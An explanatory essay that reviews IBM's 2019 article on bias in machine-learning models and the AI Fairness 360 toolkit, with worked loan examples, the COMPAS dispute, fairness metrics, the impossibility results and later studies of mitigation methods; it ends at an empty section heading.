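# Moninder Singh and IBM's 2019 Article "Think Your Artificial Intelligence Software Is Fair? Think Again"

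## What the article argues

A machine learning model derives its rules from records of past cases, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. Banks, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or release before trial. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2019) argued in *Think Your Artificial Intelligence Software Is Fair?* that these models have biases of their own, that developers can reduce them, and that AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit from IBM, could help.

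The article takes up five pages of the July/August 2019 issue of *IEEE Software*, a magazine for software professionals. It appeared in the Redirections column, edited by Tim Menzies of North Carolina State University. Its seventeen authors were all at IBM Research, in Yorktown Heights, Bangalore or New Delhi. They are listed alphabetically, so Moninder Singh's fifteenth place doesn't indicate how much of the work Singh did.

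Singh was then a research staff member at Yorktown Heights. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists sixteen by Singh from 1993 to 2024. Most of the early ones are about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one thing depends on others, and about ways to learn these networks from data. Later papers cover tools for explaining what a model does and a 2024 test of whether language models amplify social stigma.

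### The terms, in one loan decision

The article uses terms from fairness research without defining them. *AI Fairness 360* by Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), the longer technical paper on the toolkit, defines them. That paper has the article's seventeen authors and one more.

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past lending, and the model approves 60% of men who apply and 40% of women. The favorable label is the outcome that benefits the applicant, which here is "approve". Sex is the protected attribute, the characteristic that divides applicants into the groups being compared. If men have historically had a systematic advantage in getting credit, they are the privileged group and women are the unprivileged group. Group fairness is the goal that the two groups receive similar treatment or outcomes, and individual fairness is the goal that similar individuals do so. A bank could achieve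 group fairness without individual fairness if it approved men and women at the same rate but refused one of two applicants with identical incomes and debts.

The article uses "bias" to mean a systematic error, and focuses on bias that advantages the privileged group and disadvantages the unprivileged group. A fairness metric measures this bias, and bias mitigation is any procedure that reduces it in the training data or the model.

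Two of these definitions depend on a judgment. The gap between 60 and 40 is a measurement, and it counts as bias only if someone decides that the gap is an error. The toolkit paper also defines a protected attribute as one whose groups "have parity in terms of benefit received". The groups among the bank's applicants do not have parity, so the definition makes sense only as a statement of what ought to hold. Someone has to decide that sex is a protected attribute and that, say, length of employment is not, and Bellamy and colleagues leave that decision to be made for each application.

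### The steps of the argument

Bellamy and colleagues argue that the models in AI software are biased, sometimes in the ways people are and often in different ones. They are responding to "some people" who believe that software makes fairer decisions because its models, unlike humans, are not biased. The bias matters because the software is now used in finance, hiring, admissions, criminal justice and social welfare, where a bad decision can seriously harm someone.

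Singh and his coauthors grant in a single sentence that models sometimes decide better than people can alone, citing a *Harvard Business Review* piece on choosing company directors and a 2002 paper on automated mortgage underwriting. They set out to correct the belief that software decides more fairly than people because models have no bias. Their concession is important because examples of biased models show only that the reason is wrong, not whether software is fairer than people. A biased model may still be less biased than the loan officer it replaces, and the article has no example in which anyone measured the bias of both.

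The authors write that machine learning is "always a form of statistical discrimination". They mean this neutrally, since a lending model that could not tell likely defaulters from other borrowers would be useless. They consider discrimination objectionable when it systematically advantages certain groups or individuals and disadvantages others. In some areas, such as hiring and firing, it is also illegal. This test is too broad, because a lending model also systematically disadvantages people with a record of default, and few would object to that. The test works only with a list of protected attributes that specifies which groups' disadvantage counts as wrong, and the authors leave others to draw up that list.

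The article's central claim is that mitigating bias is "important and possible but difficult and too often ignored". It supports the four parts of this claim unevenly. To show that mitigation is important, the authors point to public embarrassment and, above all, injustice. They make a good case that it is difficult, since researchers had proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which cannot all hold at once, and even specialists struggle to know which mitigation method to use when. Their evidence that it is possible is the toolkit, which by then held techniques from eight published papers and two later additions, though the article reports no test of how well any of them works. They offer no evidence that bias mitigation is too often ignored, such as a survey of developers or a count of projects. The only passage on other software engineers' work, a side box on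 fairness testing, lists six pieces of research as a sign of growing interest.

The authors infer from this difficulty that guidance is needed, and then turn to AI Fairness 360. IBM employed all of them and had released the toolkit, and they close the article by inviting readers to contribute to it. The article is less promotional than a sales pitch, since the code is open source and the original methods came from the wider research community. But the authors do not compare the toolkit with any alternative, although Bellamy and colleagues had reviewed seven earlier open-source libraries in the toolkit paper.

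### Six cases and what they rest on

As evidence that models are biased, the authors give six "noteworthy examples" and refer readers to Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* for more. They cite a news report for five of the examples and a university press office for the other. The basis for these reports varies a good deal.

Individual users discovered two of the cases. The first involves sentiment analysis, software that scores how positive or negative a sentence is. A journalist at Motherboard (2017) typed short sentences into a Google tool that scores text from -1 to 1. It scored "I'm Christian" as positive, "I'm a Sikh" as more positive, and both "I'm a Jew" and a statement about being homosexual as slightly negative. Google apologized and promised to correct the specific case. The second involves photo tagging. In the summer of 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer,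 posted a screenshot showing that Google Photos had filed pictures of him and a Black friend under "Gorillas", according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google apologized for that too. Neither event is disputed, but Bellamy and colleagues write of "models" in the plural, though the evidence in each case is a handful of inputs to one company's product.

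The recidivism case rests on far more data. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a score called COMPAS, from the company Northpointe, to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. For *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not re-offend, 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. Among those who did re-offend, 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants had been labeled lower risk. The overall error rate was about the same for both groups. Race, a protected attribute, was not among the 137 questions behind the score, but leaving it out had not prevented the disparity. Northpointe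 rejected the analysis, and the dispute centered on which definition of fairness was right.

On facial analysis, the article cites an MIT News story, *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, about Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study *Gender Shades* (2018). *Gender Shades* tested how well three commercial systems could tell women from men in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The article also mentions age and mood, which could lead a reader to think the study tested those too. All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 percent.

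The system with the 34.7 percent error rate was IBM's, and its error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3 percent. Bellamy and colleagues do not say whose software it was. They also leave the companies unnamed in the text of the sentiment, photo and recruiting cases, but titles in the reference list identify those companies as Google and Amazon, while the title of the MIT News story names no company. A reader who followed up that reference would have found the connection, because MIT News quotes Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, saying that IBM had since released a more balanced model. IBM therefore had a reasonable answer available. The omission does not weaken the case as evidence of bias, but an admission would have strengthened it by showing that a company with large resources had shipped a biased model of its own.

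The fifth case, predictive policing, differs from the others because the problem begins before anyone trains a model. If two districts have the same amount of crime but police patrol one more heavily, they record more crime there. A model trained on those records predicts more crime in that district, so police send more officers there, who then record more. The authors cite an October 2017 *New Scientist* news report that such software overestimates crime in some areas. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* had already covered a case study in which software marked poor and minority communities as trouble spots for drug crime.

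The last case is a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Bellamy and colleagues write that the company abandoned it because of the bias. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. In the version that Arab News carried, Amazon had noticed by 2015 that the tool did not treat women and men alike when rating candidates for technical jobs. That version also says the technology was "returning results almost at random" when Amazon shut the project down, which would have been a reason to stop even without the bias.

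The six cases refute the belief that models are free of bias, since one sound counterexample would be enough. They cannot show how common bias is, because the authors picked them for being striking, and nobody knows how many sentiment analyzers or hiring tools would have passed the same inspection. The percentages from Broward County and *Gender Shades* are error rates inside particular systems, not estimates of the share of systems that are biased. That share matters a good deal for the further claim that developers in general need a toolkit.

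### What a developer would still need to know

A developer at the bank who reads the article and installs the toolkit could confirm that the model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, but the article does not explain what to do next. It sets no threshold above which a gap is too large and no test that a model must pass before release. It does not say whether the developer, a manager, a lawyer or someone outside the bank should decide, and it does not explicitly call for bias testing to become routine.

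The article can be partly defended for not setting a fairness threshold. If fairness depends on context, as the authors hold, using one threshold for loans, policing and photo albums would be a mistake. But that also makes it more urgent to say who should choose the threshold in each setting, and the authors don't include this question even in their list of remaining work. The five items on that list are more data sets and situations, more fairness measures, new applications such as fair pay, a wider variety of explanations, and advice on when to use which kind of explanation.

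In the note that introduces the article, the editor, Menzies, comes closest to assigning responsibility, writing that artificial intelligence software is still software and that "when software goes wrong, engineers must step in to fix the problem". On that premise, the magazine's readers have a duty to fix biased models. The authors say only that the public, researchers and practitioners need guidance.

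### Does fairness belong to the model at all?

Menzies assumes that the fault lies in the software. About five months before the article came out, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) had argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this is a category error. They hold that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a model is only one part of such a system. Several of these researchers had worked on fair machine learning themselves, and they call most individual contributions to the field excellent on their own terms. But they object to treating the data, the model and its predictions as the whole system.

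The article's main example is a risk score that a judge sees before deciding whether to release a defendant. The makers of the score might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some figure at given cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But judges follow such scores only some of the time. If a judge departs from the recommendations, the real cut-offs shift and the guarantee weakens, and if the departures are themselves biased, the guarantee may be meaningless. The same thing can happen at the bank. If the developer corrects the model until it recommends 50 of every 100 men and 50 of every 100 women, and loan officers then approve ten men it had rejected, the bank lends to 60 men and 50 women even though the model recommended equal numbers.

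Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap and describe four others. Designers carry a method into a setting where its assumptions fail (portability). They substitute a formula for a concept that is partly procedural and politically contested (formalism). They overlook how a new tool changes the people around it, as when a score for dangerousness draws a court's attention away from rehabilitation (ripple effects). And they don't ask whether to build the tool at all (solutionism). Selbst and colleagues illustrate formalism with the 80 percent guideline that American employment regulators use to flag hiring practices that select one group much less often than another. A program can compute the percentage, but falling short of the guideline only opens an inquiry, which a program cannot conduct. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business,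 and the complainant may answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have served equally well.

The article's first paragraph contains a reply to this objection. Bellamy and colleagues write that fair decision making "involves more than the application of unbiased models"; it also involves the context, the particular decision and the conflicting views of those with a stake in it. Near the end they call fairness a "context-dependent social construct". On this reading they claim only that a less biased model contributes to a fair outcome. That claim survives the objection because, although the loan officers' overrides spoil the result at the bank, the officers would have been overriding a more biased model had it stayed at 60 and 40.

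The concession does not shape the rest of the article. Singh and his coauthors want users "to easily go from raw data to a fair model", but Selbst and colleagues say a model cannot be fair apart from its use. The first item on the list of remaining work, applying the toolkit to more data sets and situations, leads directly into the portability trap, and no item concerns the judges, loan officers or applicants. Two of the article's own examples also fit the critics' position better. In predictive policing, the distortion comes from where officers went in the past, and a developer who sees only the arrest records cannot know how much crime went unrecorded elsewhere. In the other example, Amazon eventually abandoned its recruiting tool. Selbst and colleagues would consider that option first, since they advise designers to decide whether a technical solution suits the situation before considering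 how to make it fair.

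## How AI Fairness 360 measures and reduces bias

AI Fairness 360 is a Python library that can help developers measure how differently a model treats two groups and reduce the difference. A bank could use it on a lending model, for example, after first considering whether it needs the model at all, as Selbst and colleagues advise. Bellamy and colleagues built the toolkit from four classes, or kinds of component.

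The dataset class holds the features that the model uses for each applicant, such as income and debts, along with the label and the protected attribute. The developer must specify which column is the protected attribute, which of its values marks the privileged group, and which label is favorable, because the software cannot infer these from a spreadsheet. The metrics class computes the fairness metrics. The explainer class presents a metric as a line of plain text or as a file that also gives its definition and ideal value. The first release of the explainer did only this, though Bellamy and colleagues described a possible extension that would find the ages or counties where a gap is widest. The algorithms class contains the bias mitigation methods.

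Every mitigation method takes in a dataset and returns a new one, so a developer can chain the steps. At the bank, the developer would load the past decisions, set some aside for testing, and measure the gap in the rest. The developer would then apply a mitigation method, train the model, run it on the records set aside, and measure the gap again. Each new dataset keeps a link to the previous one and the details of the method that changed it, so a reviewer can trace the changes.

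The first release of AI Fairness 360 had 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms. Many of the metrics are close variants, such as the difference between two groups' error rates and the ratio of those rates. The project's GitHub page now lists 15 algorithms, and its maintainers concede there that working out which metrics and algorithms to use "may be confusing".

### Comparing loan rates

Take a second bank, with records of 100 past applicants. Of 60 men, the privileged group, 36 got loans. Of 40 women, the unprivileged group, 12 did. Statistical parity difference is the unprivileged group's rate of favorable outcomes minus the privileged group's:

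P(loan | women) − P(loan | men) = 12/40 − 36/60 = 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3

Disparate impact compares the same two rates as a ratio:

P(loan | women) / P(loan | men) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Equal rates give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, and lower values mean the privileged group does better. A developer can compute both on past decisions, before any model exists, or on a model's predictions.

The same gap can look large on one metric and small on the other. If the bank lent to only 6 percent of men and 3 percent of women, disparate impact would still be 0.5, but the parity difference would shrink to −0.03. That model would pass a test that allows any difference smaller than 0.1, but it would fail the 80 percent guideline. Neither metric shows whether the bank treated similar applicants alike. The toolkit's consistency metric checks this by measuring how similar their labels are.

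### Reweighing the records

Kamiran and Calders introduced a method called reweighing in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012). It adjusts the training data to look as if sex and loan decisions had been unrelated. Men make up 60 percent of the bank's applicants, and 48 percent of all applicants got loans. If the two were unrelated, men with loans would make up 0.6 × 0.48, or 28.8 percent, of the records. They actually make up 36 percent, so each of their records gets a weight of 28.8/36, or 0.8. The general formula is:

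weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

| Group and label | Records | Calculation | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, loan | 36 | 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Men, no loan | 24 | 0.6 × 0.52 / 0.24 | 1.3 | 31.2 |
| Women, loan | 12 | 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.12 | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Women, no loan | 28 | 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.28 | about 0.743 | 20.8 |

The weighted loan rate is 28.8/60 = 0.48 for men and 19.2/40 = 0.48 for women, so the parity difference in the training data is now 0 and disparate impact is 1. The overall loan rate stays at 48 percent, which matters to a bank with a limited amount to lend. The source code of AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) computes the same four weights from the counts.

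During training, a mistake about a woman who got a loan now counts twice as much as a mistake about a man who got one, but no record changes. Kamiran and Calders contrast this with "massaging", their more intrusive alternative, which changes the labels. At this bank, massaging would relabel eight refused women as approved and eight approved men as refused, starting with the people closest to the borderline. Reweighing, however, works only with learning algorithms that accept weights.

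Even when the weighted records have equal approval rates across groups, a model trained on them can approve the groups at different rates. The model approves every applicant who scores above a cutoff, and two groups with the same average score can have different shares above it. Kamiran and Calders say only that a model trained on such data is likely to discriminate less.

A simpler idea is to delete the sex column. Kamiran and Calders tested this by training decision trees with and without it. On US census data, used to predict high income, the gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with the column and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data, the gap fell from 34.91 points to 17.92, which is still large. Other columns, such as occupation or marital status, can contain much of the same information.

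### Treating the labels as the truth

Reweighing makes sense if the gap in the records is an error. Suppose instead that the bank's decisions were all correct: the 36 men and 12 women who got loans were creditworthy, and nobody else was. A developer would then want to know how often the model is right about each group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the others whom it approves. The toolkit has two metrics that compare these rates:

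Equal opportunity difference = TPR(women) − TPR(men)

Average odds difference = ½ × [(FPR(women) − FPR(men)) + (TPR(women) − TPR(men))]

A perfect predictor approves exactly those 36 men and 12 women. Its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 for both groups, so both metrics are 0. But its statistical parity difference is still −0.3 and its disparate impact 0.5. If the bank approved half of each group to equalize approval rates, it would have to refuse six creditworthy men and lend to eight women who were not creditworthy. The statistical parity difference would be 0, but the equal opportunity difference would rise to 12/12 − 30/36, or about 0.17.

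The choice of metric therefore depends on how much the bank trusts its labels. If loan officers used to turn down creditworthy women, a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat those refusals, and its equal opportunity difference would still be 0. Repayment records would make better labels, but the bank has them only for borrowers.

Average odds difference can be 0 even when a model's error rates differ between groups, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model approves 18 of 36 creditworthy men and 12 of 24 men who are not creditworthy, but 9 of 12 creditworthy women and 7 of 28 women who are not. The true positive rate is 0.25 higher for women and the false positive rate is 0.25 lower, so the average difference is 0. According to the AIF360 documentation, 0 indicates "equality of odds", which is wrong in this case. Another AIF360 function averages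 the absolute differences and returns 0.25, so it is the safer choice.

### The dispute over recidivism scores

The argument over the COMPAS recidivism score also stemmed from a conflict between metrics. Angwin and colleagues called the score biased because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant nearly the same thing for both races. The tables in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) support Northpointe's claim, showing that 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a higher-risk label re-offended.

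Both sides were therefore right about the numbers. Northpointe's comparison suits a judge who wants to know what a score means. ProPublica replied that things look very different to defendants, particularly those "wrongly classified as future criminals".

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why a score could pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group who re-offend. Let PPV be the share of people labeled higher risk who re-offend, and FNR the share of re-offenders labeled low risk. Here the false positive rate is the share of people who do not re-offend but have a higher-risk label. These quantities always satisfy:

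FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward County data, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If a score had a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate of about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. That gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. Some critics thought ProPublica had set its cutoff for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a significant gap remained at the higher cutoff they preferred.

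A mathematically unavoidable gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which defendants with low scores receive the minimum penalty and those with high scores receive the maximum. If the maximum were ten months longer than the minimum, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who would not have re-offended would serve on average about 2.1 months more than white defendants who would not have.

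The base rates are open to doubt. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also identified a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, which raised the overall two-year re-offending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The 63 and 59 percent figures are therefore probably too high, but the correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica based its case on.

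The toolkit includes the COMPAS data, with "did not recidivate" as the favorable label. This reverses ProPublica's terms, because a true positive is someone who had a low score and did not re-offend. With Black defendants as the unprivileged group and white defendants as the privileged group, ProPublica's counts give an equal opportunity difference and an average odds difference of −0.21 each, a statistical parity difference of −0.24 and a disparate impact of 0.63. A developer who checked only these four metrics would side with ProPublica and miss Northpointe's defense, which relies on predictive values that the toolkit can also compute.

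### What the impossibility theorem rules out

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the equation above applies once someone has picked a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions, which for the bank would be:

- Calibration within groups: of the women with a score of 0.7, 70 percent repay, and the same holds for men and for every other score.
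- Balance for the positive class: women who will repay have the same average score as men who will repay.
- Balance for the negative class: women who will default have the same average score as men who will default.

The theorem states that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Let p be the share of a group who will repay, y the average score of those people, and x the average score of the rest. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so:

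(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same for men and women. If y is 1, then x must be 0, and prediction is perfect. Otherwise, dividing gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, so p must be too. If 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women would repay, the right side is 1.5 for men and about 0.43 for women, so no imperfect score can satisfy the equation for both groups.

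In the article, Bellamy and colleagues summarize this in one line, saying it is "impossible to satisfy all definitions of fairness at the same time". They leave out both exceptions, which matter in practice, and do not say which definitions conflict. If two groups repay at the same rate, a developer can meet all three conditions, but the guaranteed way to do so is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for choosing between applicants. Nearly equal base rates also help, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when the data nearly fit one of the exceptions. A developer who gives up calibration can satisfy both balance conditions whatever the base rates.

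Statistical parity is not one of the three conditions. The perfect predictor at the second bank meets all three and still has a parity difference of −0.3. When base rates differ, parity conflicts with calibration, and also with the two balance conditions taken together. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem applies equally to scores that people assign.

### Where a developer can intervene

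A developer's access to the data and the model determines which mitigation methods they can use. Pre-processing, such as reweighing, requires the ability to alter the training data and train a model on it. In-processing requires control of the learning procedure. Post-processing requires only the model's predictions. A bank that builds its own model can therefore try all three, while a bank that licenses a finished scoring product from another company can use only post-processing.

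Adversarial debiasing is an in-processing method. It trains the lending model alongside a second model, the adversary, which is trained to guess each applicant's sex from the lending model's prediction. The lending model is rewarded for accuracy and penalized when the adversary guesses well. Sixty of the second bank's 100 applicants are men, so the adversary could be right 60 times by always guessing "man". If the lending model reproduced the bank's past decisions, the adversary could be right 64 times by guessing "man" for every approval and "woman" for every refusal. If the lending model approved men and women at the same rate, its predictions would no longer help the adversary.

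Reject option classification is a post-processing method that changes only the model's least certain decisions. If the bank normally approves scores above 0.5, it might define a band from 0.45 to 0.55. Within the band, the method approves every woman and refuses every man, so a woman with a score of 0.47 gets a loan and a man with 0.53 does not.

This method is technically the easiest to add, but the bank has to know each applicant's sex when it makes a decision and be willing to act on it. Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing to avoid that by using the protected attribute only during training. They warn that using it in predictions may lead to "reverse discrimination". Because of that risk, a bank that is legally accountable for its decisions may find it hardest to defend a method that uses sex to make them.

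### A check before release

IBM says that a development team can run the toolkit's bias detection automatically, as a systematic check. The bank's team could write a short script that runs whenever someone proposes a new version of the lending model. The script would load a fixed set of test applicants, collect the new model's predictions and compute a metric such as disparate impact for women compared with men. If the result fell outside 0.8 to 1.25, the script would report a failure and the release system would block the new version. A model that reproduced the second bank's past decisions would have a disparate impact of 0.5 and fail.

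The team should not rely on that number alone. A model that approved applicants at random would, on average, pass all four metrics, so the script also needs a minimum for accuracy. The test set also has to be large enough. With only 60 men and 40 women, a measured parity difference of −0.3 is compatible with a true difference from about −0.49 to −0.11, and one more loan to a woman would raise disparate impact from 0.5 to 0.54.

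Users don't get this check just by installing the toolkit. Bellamy and colleagues write in the article that a "built-in testing infrastructure maintains code quality", but this infrastructure tests the toolkit's own code, not the user's model, so its tests would all pass even if the bank released a badly biased model. When a contributor proposes a change, the tests confirm that the metric functions still return the right numbers and that the tutorials still run.

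The bank also has to choose what the script tests. Someone must decide to compare women with men, and perhaps older applicants with younger ones, to use disparate impact instead of equal opportunity difference, and to set the threshold at 0.8. Someone must also decide what happens when a model fails and who may override the block. Choosing the groups and the metric is hard. Bellamy and colleagues report that early mock-ups of the toolkit's online demonstration asked visitors to pick a dataset, the protected attributes and a metric, which overwhelmed even people familiar with AI. IBM's designers reduced the opening choice to one of three datasets and had the site show two protected attributes and five metrics automatically, but the bank's developers cannot leave these decisions to IBM.

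## What controlled tests of the methods show

The article reports no experiment on the mitigation methods it recommends, but Bellamy and colleagues had already tested them for the 2018 toolkit paper. They ran all nine methods on three public datasets. Adult has 45,222 US census records, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 6,167 defendants from Broward County, and German Credit covers 1,000 people with good or bad credit.

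They split each dataset at random 25 times, because one lucky split can make a method look better than it is. Each time, they used half the records for training, a fifth to choose the model's cutoff and the rest for testing. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of favorable cases and the share of unfavorable cases that a model gets right. About three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent.

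On the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing made the models fairer while reducing accuracy only slightly. Optimized pre-processing, which edits the features and labels of the training data, did about as well. Reject option classification also improved fairness but reduced accuracy significantly, and Bellamy and colleagues call it "brittle". Two post-processing methods designed to equalize error rates barely changed fairness or accuracy.

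Fairness scores varied much more from split to split than accuracy did, and the uncertainty was especially high on German Credit. Each of its test sets has only 300 people, and a metric such as equal opportunity difference compares only the creditworthy women and men among them. A bank that tested a method once on a thousand past loans could easily mistake a chance result for an improvement.

### The cost in missed cases

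Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Fairway*, compared four of the toolkit's methods with one of their own. The team worked at North Carolina State University and included Tim Menzies, who had edited the column in which the article appeared. They used logistic regression, a standard method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the features, and reported the median of ten runs. These are their results for Adult with sex as the protected attribute, where the last column gives the size of the gap without its sign:

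| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Reweighing | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Optimized pre-processing | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Reject option classification | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Fairway | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Recall, the true positive rate for everyone together, is the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies. All five methods nearly closed the gap in this rate between women and men, called the equal opportunity difference, but in different ways. Most high earners in Adult are men, so overall recall mainly reflects the rate for men. Reweighing barely changed overall recall, so the model must have started to identify a much larger share of the high-earning women. Reject option classification halved overall recall, so most of the change in the gap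 must have come from missing more of the high-earning men. The equal opportunity difference is almost the same in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that number would not notice how the methods differ.

Fairway had nearly the same problem as reject option classification on these data. The team had reason to want its own method to perform best, which makes the good result for reweighing more believable.

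The methods ranked differently on other datasets. On COMPAS, again with sex as the protected attribute, reject option classification cut the equal opportunity difference from 0.32 to 0.03, while recall rose from 0.57 to 0.62 and the false positive rate rose from 0.30 to 0.34. Since the favorable label is "did not reoffend", the model had become more lenient toward both defendants who went on to reoffend and those who did not. Fairway only reduced the gap to 0.21, and with race as the protected attribute it widened the gap from 0.09 to 0.13. On German Credit, the model approved 99 percent of the people with good credit before any mitigation, so the equal opportunity difference was only 0.04.

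These two tests are early evidence for trying reweighing first when a developer can retrain the model. But they cover only three datasets and a few simple kinds of model, and they don't systematically show what happened to each group.

### Who gains and who loses

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of eight mitigation methods, including reweighing and adversarial debiasing, on each group separately. They applied the methods to five datasets with four kinds of model and ran each combination 20 times. Testing one protected attribute at a time gave 32 tasks and 256 method-task pairs.

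The share of the privileged group that received the favorable prediction fell significantly in 52.0 percent of the pairings and rose in 7.4 percent. For the unprivileged group, it rose in 64.1 percent and fell in 3.1 percent. On average across the tasks, reweighing lowered the privileged groups' rate from 48.9 to 44.6 percent and raised the unprivileged groups' rate from 34.8 to 38.5 percent. The methods that improved fairness most also tended to change both groups' rates the most.

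Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off. Earlier studies of image and text models had found a worse result, leveling down, in which mitigation narrows the gap by making results worse for every group or for only the best-off group. With tabular data, however, the unprivileged group usually gains.

If men used to get loans they could not repay, refusing those loans corrects an error, and the privileged group's loss is not an objection. But the true positive rate of privileged groups also fell significantly in 50.8 percent of the pairings. If the labels are right, the models in those pairings now turn down qualified people they would have approved before.

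The false positive rate of the unprivileged group rose in 60.9 percent of the pairings, meaning that more people in that group received a favorable prediction that their labels did not support. Chen and colleagues argue that this can count as a benefit, since the person still gets the favorable outcome. That is reasonable for a job interview, but a borrower who gets a loan and then defaults may end up worse off.

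They also tried to avoid the trade-off with MirrorFair, by their account the strongest of the eight methods. MirrorFair combines the predictions of a model trained on the real records with those of a model trained on altered copies. They applied it only to the unprivileged group and left the privileged group's original predictions unchanged. The unprivileged group kept its gains, the privileged group lost nothing, and accuracy did not differ significantly from ordinary MirrorFair's in 28 of the 32 tasks. Statistical parity difference was significantly worse than with ordinary MirrorFair in 16 tasks and better in one, because the privileged group's rate of favorable predictions no longer fell toward the unprivileged group's.

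For a bank, this variant has two drawbacks. It raised the overall rate of favorable predictions by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair, so a bank with a fixed amount to lend may not have enough money for the additional loans. It also requires the bank to use a different procedure for women's applications than for men's when it decides on them, which carries the same legal risk as reject option classification.

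### Thirty metrics in ten groups

All of these tests rely on a handful of metrics, although the toolkit offers dozens. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) asked how many of these metrics measure different things. They computed 26 metrics for a model's predictions and four for the data alone on seven datasets. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary logistic regression, one with reweighing and one with a method that builds fairness into training, repeating this over 25 splits. They then grouped the metrics whose values rose and fell together.

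The 26 prediction metrics formed seven groups, and the four data metrics formed three. Disparate impact, statistical parity difference, average odds difference and equal opportunity difference, the four metrics Bellamy and colleagues used in the toolkit paper's test, were all in the same group. Bellamy and colleagues had noticed that the four seemed correlated. Because the metrics overlap in this way, success on all four is closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

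Metrics from different groups often disagreed. Under the toolkit's usual limits, which allow a difference of up to 0.1 or a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the share of prediction metrics by which a model was unfair ranged from 23 percent on data about students' grades to 77 percent on data about survivors of the *Titanic*. On COMPAS, the ordinary model was unfair by all eight metrics in the group that contains the toolkit paper's four, but fair by the metrics that compare how often each kind of prediction turns out wrong. ProPublica and Northpointe had relied on much the same two kinds of metric when they disagreed about COMPAS.

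A developer could also get a reassuring result by picking an uninformative metric. One set of six metrics uses formulas from economics to measure inequality between groups of people, and all seven models counted as fair on four of the six. Values on those four were typically around 0.001 to 0.003 whatever the data, far below the limit of 0.1. Another set contains only one metric, the overall share of people who get the favorable prediction, which does not compare groups.

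After reweighing, 13 of the 26 metrics on Adult moved toward their ideal values and 13 moved away. At least five metrics got worse on each of the seven datasets. These counts do not show how far each metric moved, so they do not cancel out the large improvements in the other tests. But because some metrics improved while others got worse, a report of "improved fairness" has to name the metric.

Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which type of fairness matters and then testing one metric from the matching group. This saves work, but metrics that move together can still lead to different conclusions about whether a model is fair. On the student data, the model was unfair by disparate impact but fair by statistical parity difference. The grouping is also based on one family of simple models tested on seven datasets. The perfect predictor at the second bank shows that two metrics in the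 same group can give completely different results.

### The data and the labels

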